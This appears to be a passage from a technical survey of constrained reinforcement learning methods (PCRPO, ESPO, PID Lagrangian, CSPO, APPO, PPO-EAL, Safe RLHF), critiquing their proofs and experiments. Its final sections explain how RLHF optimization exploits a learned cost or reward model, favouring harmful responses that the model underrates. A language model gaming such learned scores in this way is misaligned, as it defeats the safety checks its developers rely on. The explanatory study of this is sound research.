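The method works because g_C⁺ is perpendicular to g_R and g_R⁺ is perpendicular to g_C, so adding g_C⁺ does not change reward and adding g_R⁺ does not change cost. For a small step, reward rises by ½α|g_R|² sin²θ and cost falls by ½α|g_C|² sin²θ. Both improvements are positive for any θ between 90 and 180 degrees, but they shrink to zero as θ approaches 180.

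### Where the combined step stops

In the two-action example, the angle is always exactly 180 degrees because the policy has only one parameter and "fast" brings both more reward and more cost. Projection therefore reduces both gradients to zero, and the policy stops as soon as it enters the band. With a band from 0.2 to 0.3 and the natural gradient steps used for CRPO, with α = 0.1, a policy that starts from p = 0.1 stops at 0.232 and earns less than it could. A policy that starts from p = 0.6 stops at 0.290, which is over the limit.

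Larger problems have a milder form of this. At a constrained optimum where the limit binds, the reward gradient equals ν times the cost gradient, so g_R and g_C point in opposite directions. The combined step is correctly zero there, but it is also zero at the optimum for every other limit inside the band, and PCRPO does not favor the optimum for d. The width of the band therefore determines how far the final cost may be from d.

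Gu, Sel and colleagues offer a version in which the band shrinks during training. Their pseudocode replaces h with h − h/T at each of T iterations, which leaves about 37 percent of the original width at the end, although they describe the band in the text as shrinking to zero.

### What the PCRPO paper proves

The paper's two theorems cover angles from 0 to just under 180 degrees. They assume exact gradients whose rate of change is at most L and a step size of at most 1/L. Under these conditions, each combined step increases J_R − J_C, the reward return minus the cost return.

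This is a weak guarantee for a constrained problem. In the two-action example, J_R − J_C equals 1 + p, which is highest at p = 1, where the cost is far over the limit. Gu, Sel and colleagues also conclude that the method converges to the optimal performance, but an increase in J_R − J_C does not imply this. Their theorems also exclude the 180-degree angle that occurs at a binding optimum.

The practical algorithm also departs from the theorems by applying the projection to natural gradients and limiting the KL divergence of each step, so it still needs the Fisher matrix. A step's ordinary dot product with a natural gradient doesn't reliably show whether the step helps. If (2, 0) and (−1, 1) were the natural gradients and the Fisher matrix had rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), the ordinary reward gradient would be (2, −1.6). The step (0.5, 1) would then lower reward, even though its dot product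 with (2, 0) is positive.

Noise in the gradient estimates also biases the step, because the projection is computed from the same estimates that it combines. Gu, Sel and colleagues cite earlier work in which this bias kept similar methods from converging, and they recommend estimating the long-run reward and cost accurately before each step.

### ESPO: more samples when the gradients conflict

*Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces ESPO (efficient safe policy optimization), which keeps PCRPO's three kinds of step but varies the number of samples used for each step. The default batch has X samples. After a combined step with conflicting gradients, the next batch has X(1 + ζ⁺) samples, where ζ⁺ ≥ 0. After any other step, it has X(1 + ζ⁻) samples, where ζ⁻ ≤ 0.

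The projection formula helps explain why data are more useful when the two gradients conflict. In the two-parameter case, the combined step (0.5, 1) equals 0.75 g_R + 1 g_C, whereas both weights would be 0.5 without a conflict. Errors in the estimate of g_R therefore count 1.5 times as much, and errors in the estimate of g_C count twice as much, so using more data to reduce them improves the step more.

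Gu, Shi and colleagues write that PCRPO had no theoretical analysis, and they prove three results. The first is for the tabular case, gives the same convergence rate as CRPO's theorem, and also applies to PCRPO. It requires the same conditions as CRPO's theorem, with h⁺ as the tolerance, and the band's lower edge must be exactly d. Like CRPO's theorem, it covers only a randomly drawn policy, although the program returns the last one. The proof extends CRPO's to combined steps. A combined step reduces the divergence from the best feasible policy by a weighted sum of the reward gap and the excess cost, and the excess cost cannot be negative if the band starts at d.

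One step of the proof assumes that the two weights in a projected step add up to at most 2. They add up to 1.75 in the example, but to about 4.6 if one gradient is ten times as long as the other with the same angle between them. The theorem therefore needs an extra assumption that limits how much the gradients' lengths can differ.

According to the second result, once a policy's cost falls below d + h⁺, it never rises above that level again, provided the steps are small, the value estimates are exact and the weights are chosen suitably. The proof puts all the weight on cost, whereas the proof of the first result puts at least half on reward. The experiments use equal weights, which satisfy the weight condition in the first proof but not the second.

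The third result is that ESPO needs fewer samples than the same method with a fixed batch size. It assumes that the estimation error decreases linearly as the batch grows, which is reasonable only for small changes in batch size. It does not quantify the reduction in samples.

### The experiments

Gu, Sel and colleagues built a benchmark called Safety-MuJoCo, in which the costs include a robot's energy use and, on some tasks, falling over. PCRPO earned more reward than CRPO, at lower cost, on both walking and standing up. The researchers did not enforce the cost limit for either method during the first 640,000 steps. On Walker, they tested four versions of PCRPO's band, two of which shrank over time, and all four balanced reward and cost better than CRPO.

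PCRPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and PCPO (a projection-based relative of CPO) were each trained for ten million steps on two speed-limit tasks from OmniSafe. On Hopper, PCRPO earned the most reward and stayed within the cost limit, while CUP and PPO-Lagrangian had trouble staying within it. On Ant, PCRPO earned about as much reward as the other methods and again stayed within the limit, while CUP and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it.

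The band may explain part of the Hopper result. The cost limit was 25 and the band ran from 16 to 25, so PCRPO began to lower the cost well before it reached the limit. The multiplier methods had no such margin. The paper presents these results as learning curves and does not report the number of seeds, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

Gu, Shi and colleagues used at least three seeds. The table shows how many million samples ESPO collected and how its batch size differed from the default.

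| Task | Baselines | ESPO | Reduction | Batch after a conflict | Batch otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 8 | 5.7 | 29% | +10% | −30% |
| Walker | 8 | 6.2 | 23% | unchanged | −50% |
| Humanoid standing up | 8 | 5.1 | 36% | unchanged | −50% |
| Hopper | 10 | 7.3 | 27% | +10% | −40% |
| Ant | 10 | 7.6 | 24% | +10% | −40% |

ESPO achieved higher reward than CRPO and PCRPO on Reacher and Walker, and about the same reward as PCRPO on the standing task, while staying within the cost limits. On the standing task, it took about three quarters as long to train as the other two methods.

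These results show that much smaller batches are often enough, but they are weaker evidence that gradient conflict is a good signal for when to collect more samples. On two of the five tasks, ESPO never used a batch larger than the default. On Reacher, its total sample count implies that only about 3 percent of the batches were the larger size, if the settings stayed constant over the 500 rounds. Nearly all of the saving there came from using batches 30 percent smaller than the baselines'. The paper's ablations vary the cost limit and the two batch sizes but do not compare ESPO with a fixed batch of the same average size, which would show whether the timing of the extra samples matters.

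Gu, Shi and colleagues also counted the updates on the standing task. ESPO made 298 reward steps, 199 combined steps and 3 cost steps, while CRPO made 178 reward steps and 322 cost steps. They conclude that ESPO spent 99.4 percent of its updates improving reward inside the safe region, but they count costs up to h⁺ above the limit as safe. The limit was 1,400 and ESPO took combined steps at costs between 1,400 and 1,700, so all 199 started from policies over the limit. ESPO was therefore over the limit in at least 202 of its 500 updates, which is still fewer than CRPO's 322.

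### The settings that replace the multiplier's learning rate

PCRPO has no multiplier to tune, but the user has to choose the two edges of the band, whether it shrinks, and the weights. With ESPO, the user also has to choose the two changes in batch size. The edges are easier to choose than a learning rate because they are in units of cost, so h⁺ is the excess that the user will tolerate before the updates stop optimizing reward. The edges still varied a good deal between tasks in the PCRPO paper, where the band extended 12.5 percent of the limit to either side on Walker and 50 percent on Ant.

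The weights depend on the scale of the reward. If all rewards in the two-parameter case were ten times larger, the combined direction would be (5, 5.5), and the cost would fall only about 15 percent as fast for a step of the same length.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have applied the projection in new settings. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses PCRPO's two formulas to train a policy from recorded data alone. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a symmetric projection to clipped PPO losses when an agent must reach a goal safely at the lowest cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) resolves the conflict between the two gradients in the space of actions instead of network weights, while the agent is collecting data.

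In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) replace PCRPO's fixed weights by weighting each projected gradient by the inverse of its length. They point out that PCRPO's theorems cover only the summed objective. With equal weights, if the cost gradient is ten times as long as the reward gradient, the standard smoothness bound guarantees a rise in reward only for steps of about 0.04/L or less, far below the 1/L that PCRPO's theorems allow. They prove that with their weights, every step taken when the gradients conflict improves both objectives, at a step size that does not depend on the angle between the gradients or the ratio of their lengths. The proof assumes exact gradients, and the second objective is a measure of future constraint violations to be minimized, instead of a cost return with a limit d.

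*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the combined step's failure to account for where the limit is. Its method, BSPG, adds to g_R⁺ a term along the cost gradient, proportional to the distance between the current cost and d. This term lowers the cost when the policy is over the limit and raises it when the policy is under. In the two-action example, g_R⁺ is zero, but the added term still moves p toward 0.25 from either side.

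Fan and colleagues prove that the cost converges to d if the gradients are exact, the cost gradient never vanishes and the steps shrink suitably. This is the right target only if the limit binds, because if the best policy has a cost below d, the pull toward d moves the agent away from that policy. On a navigation task with PPO as the optimizer, BSPG earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO and stayed close to the limit, while the other two settled well below it. Fan and colleagues caution that one task does not establish a general ranking.

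PCRPO still has trouble with several simultaneous limits. In *LOCU*, Lim and Yoo (2026) tested it over five seeds on simulated two-legged and four-legged robots with separate limits on balance, height and foot timing, and it did not converge reliably. They suggest that it may need further stabilization because the costs have different scales and the limits are violated intermittently. Their own method met all three limits on both robots, but it is a second-order method that computes a natural gradient for the reward and for every cost.

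## CSPO and PPO-EAL: adding a penalty to a learned multiplier

CSPO and PPO-EAL keep the learned multiplier ν of PPO-Lagrangian, which CRPO and PCRPO do not have. Because the multiplier alone responds late, both methods add a penalty that depends on the current violation.

### Why the multiplier lags

Suppose the policy in the two-action example is at p = 0.35, and ν starts at 0 with a step size of 0.5. The cost exceeds the limit by 0.10, so each update raises ν by 0.05. If the violation stayed at 0.10, ν would need 40 updates to reach 2, the value at which "fast" stops being worthwhile. But until ν reaches 2, the policy gradient keeps raising p, the probability of "fast", so the violation grows.

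The same delay occurs on the way down. Once ν passes 2, p begins to fall, but ν keeps rising while p is above 0.25. ν therefore peaks just as p returns to the limit, and p keeps falling until ν is back at 2. Below the limit, ν can fall by at most 0.125 per update, because the cost can be at most 0.25 below d. If ν is 4 when p crosses the limit, it takes at least 16 updates to return to 2, and the agent gives up reward in all of them.

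Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recorded this pattern on a simulated four-legged robot, with ν a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. They recognized it from control engineering, where adding up past violations, as the ordinary update does, is called integral control. A badly tuned integral controller oscillates in the same way. Making ν change faster is not an easy fix, because convergence proofs for these methods have relied on ν changing more slowly than the policy.

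### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is the standard one for such controllers. With Δ = J_C − d for the current violation and I for the running sum of violations, never below zero, they set

ν = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, J_C − previous J_C)).

The K_I term alone is the ordinary multiplier. The proportional term, K_P · Δ, responds at once. With K_P = 10, it adds 1 to ν at p = 0.35 and subtracts 1 at p = 0.15, so it corrects in both directions. The derivative term raises ν while the cost is increasing, even when it is below the limit, which slows its approach.

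The integral term is still necessary because, without it, holding ν at 2 would require a permanent violation of 0.2, at p = 0.45. But the integral term alone does not damp oscillations in the two-action example, where reward and cost are both linear in p. With very small steps, p and ν circle the optimum forever. Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds damping that grows with the square of the cost gradient.

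On four Safety Gym tasks, adding the proportional term to PPO-Lagrangian reduced total violations over a wide range of K_I. A large K_I without the proportional term also removed the oscillations, but ν then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. Separately, the researchers multiplied all rewards by 10 or by 0.1, which changed learning a great deal. When they rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, the learning curves were nearly identical across reward scales.

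The three gains need tuning, and settings do not always carry over. In the 2026 comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, PPO with a PID multiplier got a reward of 6.4 on the PointGoal navigation task, compared with 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian.

PID control also has a weakness when combined with PPO. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that the proportional and integral terms together have the same effect as adding a squared penalty to the objective. The equivalence is exact for equality constraints. For limits such as J_C ≤ d it is local, meaning that both methods settle at the same points. Because the equivalence requires a single policy step per multiplier update, the proof does not cover PPO, which takes many.

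In the two-action example, suppose p = 0.35, the integral part of ν is 2 and K_P = 10. PID control then fixes ν at 3 for the whole round, and every policy step lowers p, even below 0.25, until clipping or early stopping halts the decrease. With the equivalent penalty inside the loss, the weight on cost decreases with p, to 2.5 at p = 0.30 and 2 at p = 0.25, where p stops falling.

### CSPO: the shortest step back to the limit

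CSPO (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization) puts such a penalty in the loss and derives its strength from the cost gradient. As in CPO, let c be the excess of cost over the limit and b the gradient of the cost with respect to the network's parameters. To first order, a step Δθ reaches the limit if c + bᵀΔθ = 0. The shortest such step is parallel to b, because any sideways component adds length without changing the cost. Solving for its length gives

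Δθ = −(c / |b|²) · b.

The step has length c/|b|, so for a given violation it is longer where the cost is flatter. The step is the shortest in Euclidean distance between parameters, so CSPO does not need the Fisher matrix that CPO uses in its recovery step.

Estimates of c and b are noisy, so CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the violation. It also does not take the step directly. It subtracts a squared hinge from the objective,

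L_R(θ) − ν · c(θ) − (α/2) · w · max(0, c(θ))²,  with w = 1/|b|²,

where c(θ) is the surrogate estimate of the excess at the new parameters. At the start of a round, the gradient of the last term gives exactly α times the shortest step. The gradient of the whole objective is

∇L_R − (ν + α · w · max(0, c)) · ∇c,

so the policy responds to an effective multiplier, which is ν plus an amount that appears and disappears with the violation.

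If the parameter in the two-action example is the logit of p, log(p/(1 − p)), as in a typical network output, the slope of the cost is p(1 − p). At p = 0.35 the slope is 0.2275, so with α = 1 the penalty adds 0.10/0.2275², or 1.93, to the multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian would need almost 39 updates at that violation to raise its multiplier by the same amount. If ν is still zero, the penalty holds p at about 0.355 instead of letting it climb toward 1, and the growing multiplier then brings p down to 0.25.

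However, the added amount depends only on the cost, so it would still be 1.93 if all rewards were ten times larger. Belouadah and colleagues' guarantee that a small step reduces the violation has the same limitation, because it holds only when the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to the size of the reward gradient and to 1/α.

### Why the solutions stay the same

CSPO needs the multiplier because a squared penalty, unlike the hinge in P3O by Zhang and colleagues, is not exact at a finite factor. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are the first-order optimality conditions for a constrained problem, require that the policy meets the limit, ν is not negative, ν is zero unless the cost is exactly at the limit, and the reward gradient equals ν times the cost gradient. The squared hinge and its gradient are both zero at every policy within the limit, including at the limit,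 where the squared hinge has no corner. The penalty therefore leaves all four conditions unchanged, and CSPO has the same KKT points as the original problem.

The proof holds for any weight w, so it supports adding a squared hinge but not this particular choice of weight. The penalty is zero below the limit, so CSPO is then as slow as PPO-Lagrangian to lower a multiplier that has grown too large. CSPO can only make this situation rarer, by ending violations before ν has grown much.

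### Where the linear estimate fails

With α = 1 and the correction alone, one step from p = 0.35 changes the logit by −0.44 and brings p to about 0.258, very close to the limit. At p = 0.95, the slope is only 0.0475 and the excess is 0.70, so the step has length 14.7 and takes p to about 0.000008. A change of 4.0 would have reached the limit. The reward gradient also nearly vanishes at such a small p, so plain gradient steps of size 1 would need tens of thousands of updates to bring p back.

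The formula takes a small gradient to mean that the limit is far away, but it may also mean that the gradient is about to change. The implementation therefore keeps w within a fixed range and smooths it over successive rounds. It computes w once per round, which requires one extra gradient, and then treats it as a constant. Adam's small steps and the stopping rule on KL divergence further restrict the movement.

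Belouadah and colleagues also tried setting α automatically to the violation divided by d, capped at 1. In the example, this gives 0.4 at p = 0.35 and the full correction at p = 0.95, where the linear estimate is least reliable. In their experiments, the automatic rule controlled cost about as well as a fixed α but did not consistently improve reward.

### How quickly CSPO recovers

The experiments cover nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, ten million steps and five seeds. CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine. On the four navigation tasks, it earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. On PointButton, for example, it earned 10.2 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 9.1. Results on the running tasks were more mixed: on HalfCheetah, CSPO earned 2,008, while FOCOPS earned 2,871 and also stayed within the limit.

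Final averages are a poor measure of delay, so Belouadah and colleagues introduced three further measures. Time to safety is the number of epochs (20,000 steps each) from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit. Reward preservation is the reward after recovery divided by the reward before it. Violation frequency is the share of epochs over the limit after the first 30 percent of training. The table gives the average time to safety. It includes APPO, an earlier method with a squared penalty, introduced by Dai, Ji and colleagues in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

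| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| PointButton | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| CarGoal | 7.2 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| CarButton | 11.8 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Ant | 14.0 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Humanoid | 9.7 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.3 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Hopper | 20.7 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Swimmer | 8.7 | 12.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

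The two methods with a squared penalty generally recovered much faster than the two without one, which is good evidence that the penalty compensates for the delay. Faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. On PointGoal, CSPO spent 66 epochs over the limit and PPO-Lagrangian spent 112, but on Ant both spent about 122, so CSPO must have crossed the limit more often and for shorter periods. Reward preservation was close to 1 for most methods and tasks, so it hardly distinguishes the methods.

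The case for weighting by the cost gradient is weaker. Belouadah and colleagues say that CSPO's lead over APPO isolates the benefit of the weight, but APPO also differs in where its penalty begins and how it updates ν. APPO also recovered faster than CSPO on three tasks. They chose α = 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation, but kept one setting for each baseline throughout. Running CSPO with w fixed at 1 would test the weight directly. The weight does change behavior as intended on Humanoid, where recovery took 2.3 epochs when the cost was flat and 6.2 when it was steep.

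### Augmented Lagrangians and APPO

Combining a multiplier with a squared penalty is an old idea in optimization, dating from around 1970. The standard form for an inequality, due to R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, is

J_R − (1/2σ) · ( max(0, ν + σc)² − ν² ),

with c again the excess and σ the penalty factor. Its effective multiplier is max(0, ν + σc). Above the limit this is ν plus σ times the violation, much as in CSPO. Below the limit c is negative, so the effective multiplier is smaller than ν, and it reaches zero only when the cost is ν/σ under the limit.

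This corrects errors in both directions. With σ = 10 and ν = 2 in the two-action example, the weight on cost is 1.5 at p = 0.20 and 2.5 at p = 0.30, and the objective has a single maximum at p = 0.25. If ν overshoots to 3, the maximum moves to p = 0.15, whereas a penalty that acts only above the limit would let the policy fall to p = 0.

APPO uses this form with PPO's clipped surrogates. Dai and colleagues derive it by adding a variable for the unused part of the cost allowance, which turns the limit into an equation, and then solving for that variable. They update the multiplier by ν ← max(0, ν + σc), which sets it to the effective multiplier. In the example, if ν starts at 0 and the policy is fully optimized, p settles at 0.45, where the effective multiplier is 2. The next update therefore sets ν to 2, which took 40 updates in the problem at the start of this section, where the violation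 was fixed at 0.10. The gain is smaller in practice because training never fully optimizes a neural network policy between multiplier updates.

"Exact" has a different meaning here than for P3O, because an augmented Lagrangian gives the correct solution only at the correct multiplier ν, even if its penalty factor σ is large. In a nonconvex problem, a constrained optimum need not be a maximum of the ordinary Lagrangian even at the correct ν, so gradient steps may move away from it. As Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien explain, a large enough finite σ adds the curvature that makes every well-behaved local optimum a local maximum of the augmented Lagrangian. Too large a σ makes the problem ill-conditioned, which slows training. APPO increases σ by a constant multiple whenever the cost is too far from its target, and never lowers σ.

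Dai and colleagues tested APPO on eight simulated tasks. It had the highest reward within the limit on six, tied with a plain multiplier method on one, and finished slightly behind the PID method on Humanoid. Some of the leads were small. On Ball Circle, for example, the reward was 768 for APPO and 761 for the PID method, with confidence intervals of more than 20 on each.

### PPO-EAL

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, simplify the objective to

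J_R − ν · c − (σ/2) · max(0, c)²,

with one such pair of terms per limit. This is CSPO with a constant weight. They describe it as Rockafellar's augmented Lagrangian, but it is a different function, because its penalty stops at the limit. The error is in the proof, which chooses the extra variable to minimize the squared term alone, although the variable also appears in the term with ν.

The difference affects their exactness theorem. According to the theorem, for a large enough σ and ν near its optimal value, any feasible policy where the objective has zero gradient is a KKT point. In the two-action example with ν = 2, the objective is flat everywhere below the limit. The policy p = 0.1 therefore meets the theorem's conditions, but it is not a KKT point because it is below the limit while ν is positive. The full algorithm would not settle there, because ν would fall. The theorem is too strong,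 but the method still has the right solutions as its targets, since any point where both the policy and the multiplier stop changing satisfies the KKT conditions.

A variant, PPO-EAL-m, adds what Ding and colleagues call momentum to the multiplier update:

ν ← max(0, ν + step size · c + k_d · (J_C − previous J_C)).

The changes in J_C add up to the total change in cost over many updates, so this is the proportional term of PID control, apart from the cutoff at zero. PPO-EAL-m therefore uses both remedies for the delay, one in the multiplier and one in the loss.

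Ding and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks, with limits on how often the robot may exceed thresholds such as joint speed. On the hardest, a walking four-legged robot with three limits, PPO-EAL earned a reward of 27.54, PPO-EAL-m 27.59 and PPO-Lagrangian 27.07, all within the limits. P3O earned 25.65 and slightly exceeded one limit. PPO without limits earned 27.19, less than either version of PPO-EAL. Since the best constrained policy cannot beat the best unconstrained one, gaps of this size may come from the training runs and not from how the methods handle the limits.

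These figures come from a single random seed. Over five seeds, PPO-EAL averaged 8.4 torque violations per 100,000 samples against a limit of 5, and only the default seed clearly met all three limits. The momentum term lowered the average to 4.2, though two of the five runs still failed. This is stronger evidence for the proportional term than the main comparison is for the penalty.

The penalty in these runs was also small. The theory requires a sufficiently large σ, but Ding and colleagues set it equal to the multiplier's learning rate. Runs with σ up to 20 times higher still met the limits, but runs with σ 50 and 100 times higher did not. They attribute these failures to amplified noise and to leaving k_d unchanged. They also tried the method on a physical robot arm assembling gears.

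## Safe RLHF: a learned multiplier in language model fine-tuning

PPO-Lagrangian also works for fine-tuning language models. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often adjust its behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. PPO then trains the language model to write responses that score well. A KL-divergence penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training.

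In the terms of a CMDP, the prompt x is the state, the whole response y is the action and the language model is the policy. The reward model supplies a reward R(x, y) for helpfulness. If another learned network, the cost model, scores harm as C(x, y), the constrained problem is

maximize E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)  subject to  E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where π_ref is the reference model and β the price on moving away from it. CPO recentres its trust region on the current policy at every update. The reference model stays fixed, so this KL term limits the total change over a training run, while PPO's clipping limits each update.

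The KL term also changes the two-action example. If the reference policy goes fast half the time and β = 0.5, the best odds of "fast" for a given multiplier ν are exp((2 − ν)/β), so p = 0.25 is the unique best policy at ν = 2.55. Without the KL term, every p was equally good at the right multiplier. A fixed multiplier can therefore find the constrained optimum here, but only if it is set very precisely. At β = 0.05, an error of 0.1 in ν changes the odds by a factor of about 7.

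### Separate labels for help and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this constrained formulation to RLHF in *Safe RLHF*. If a user asks for help with a crime, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so an annotator giving a single ranking must decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Safe RLHF therefore collects separate judgments. Annotators first label each response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then rank the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent on a single combined ranking.

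The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings alone. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, by minimizing

−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l)),

where σ is the logistic function, y_w is the more harmful response of the pair, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term gives the more harmful response a higher cost. It depends only on the difference, so adding 100 to every cost would not change it, and a cost limit would have no fixed meaning. The other two terms fix the zero point by pushing harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below.

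Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead. Because costs can be negative, very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. RePO and CS-RLHF are designed to prevent this.

### The loss and the multiplier

The reward and cost scores arrive only at the last token of a response. As in PPO-Lagrangian for robots, the program estimates separate advantages for reward and cost. It then minimizes

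(1/(1 + ν)) · [ −(clipped reward surrogate) + ν · (clipped cost surrogate) ],

plus an ordinary text-prediction loss on example answers. Half of the KL penalty goes into the reward and half into the cost. After the division by 1 + ν, the penalty has weight β/2 at every value of ν, but the reward's weight shrinks as ν grows. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty's weight relative to the reward is 0.05 at ν = 0 and 0.15 at ν = 2. A higher price on cost therefore also ties the model more closely to its reference, and training settles at a slightly different policy from the optimum for a fixed β.

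The published formula also clips the cost surrogate with a minimum, whereas P3O and CSPO use a maximum. As a result, the cost term stops pushing a costly token's probability down once it has risen past the clipping range. Clipping the combined advantage A_R − νA_C, as PPO-Lagrangian does, avoids this problem.

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of the multiplier,

log ν ← log ν + α · ν · (J_C − d),

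using a moving average of recent cost scores for J_C. This keeps ν positive without a cutoff at zero. For small steps, ν changes by about αν²(J_C − d), so a low multiplier reacts slowly. With α = 0.04 and a cost 3 above the limit, ν takes almost 70 updates to rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The ordinary rule with the same α would take 4.

### Three rounds of training

The initial model was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. The reward and cost models were the same size. Dai and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, collecting new responses and labels and training new reward and cost models in each round. Before the second and third rounds, they also searched for prompts that still led to harmful answers (red teaming) and added them to the training set. The table gives the settings and the cost model's accuracy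 on test data. The paper defines d with the opposite sign from the one used here.

| Round | Cost limit d | Starting ν | Step size α | Pairs ranked correctly | Responses classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 74.2% | 85.9% |

Annotators judged 53.08 percent of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent after the third round. People also compared the models' answers, and the researchers converted the results to Elo scores. The final model gained 364 points in helpfulness and 238 in harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89 and 80 percent of comparisons with the original. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

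These were large improvements for a 2023 model of this size. But each round also introduced new labels, prompts, reward models and cost models, so the totals do not measure the multiplier's contribution alone.

Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by training models on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, then using GPT-4 to compare their answers with the original model's. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Even the models trained with weights of 1 and 2 improved less than those trained with Safe RLHF.

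This supports learning the multiplier as a way to avoid a search over weights. It is weaker evidence that a changing multiplier reaches policies that no fixed one can. In an idealized problem with a KL term, fixing ν at its final value gives the same solution. The gap between 2 and 5 is also wide, given how much small errors in ν matter.

Two other comparisons support the label design. PPO trained on a single combined ranking improved helpfulness but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did. Using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost also reduced harm much less, which suggests that the rankings give the policy more information than the safe-or-unsafe labels alone.

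### From state shift to cost-model error

For robots, the main theoretical obstacle was that a new policy visits states the old one did not. This problem does not arise when a language model answers one prompt per episode and the whole response counts as a single action. The only states are then the prompts, which come from the same set whatever the policy does, so the term in Achiam and colleagues' bound that accounts for a change in states disappears.

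Some of the error remains because PPO works token by token. The state for each token includes the earlier tokens of the response, which depend on the policy, but PPO's ratio corrects only for the current token. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens, and that product varies too much to be useful. If each of 200 tokens became 10 percent more likely, it would be about 190 million. Longer conversations also bring back state shift between turns, since a user's next message depends on the last answer. Dai and colleagues trained and tested only on single-turn exchanges.

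A more serious problem is that the cost is an estimate. A simulator can count a robot's collisions, but the cost model predicts how people would judge a response. If it underestimates harm on average, the measured average cost is too low by the same amount. Suppose the cost model in the two-action example gives "fast" a cost of 0.2 instead of 1. A policy that always goes fast then appears to meet the limit of 0.25 when its true cost is four times that limit, and the multiplier falls toward zero. A better optimizer would not help, because it would rely on the same cost estimates.

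The test accuracies above do not measure this error because they come from earlier responses, while PPO keeps searching for new ones with high reward and low estimated cost. That search favors responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization can turn small imperfections in a learned score into systematic exploitation. The KL term limits how far the search can go, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it has proven inadequate on its own.

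The 2.45 percent figure is more informative than a low average from the cost model because people judged the final answers, but it applies only to one set of prompts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the finished system with new human judgments and adversarial prompts for the same reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. Setting d at −3 leaves a margin for error, but the method doesn't show that this margin is large enough.

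### A limit on the reward model's score

Reward models have the same weakness. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and training a second reward model on its labels. Optimizing the second model's score too far can lower the gold score.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses constraints to stop optimization before further increases in reward reduce quality. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how similar a reply's wording was to a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text-quality measures stood in for human evaluation.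 When PPO maximized either reward alone, the evaluation score rose until what they call the proxy point and then fell. Because the two rewards are correlated, they fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from many runs and found that the best pair of reward values differed from the two separate proxy points.

Their most successful method maximizes closeness to the original model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. Each reward has a multiplier, which can become negative to push the reward back down if it overshoots. Another version only requires each reward to reach its proxy point, and the intent reward went past its point. To keep training stable, the researchers bounded the multipliers and measured violations from actual rewards instead of value network estimates, which were inaccurate early in training.

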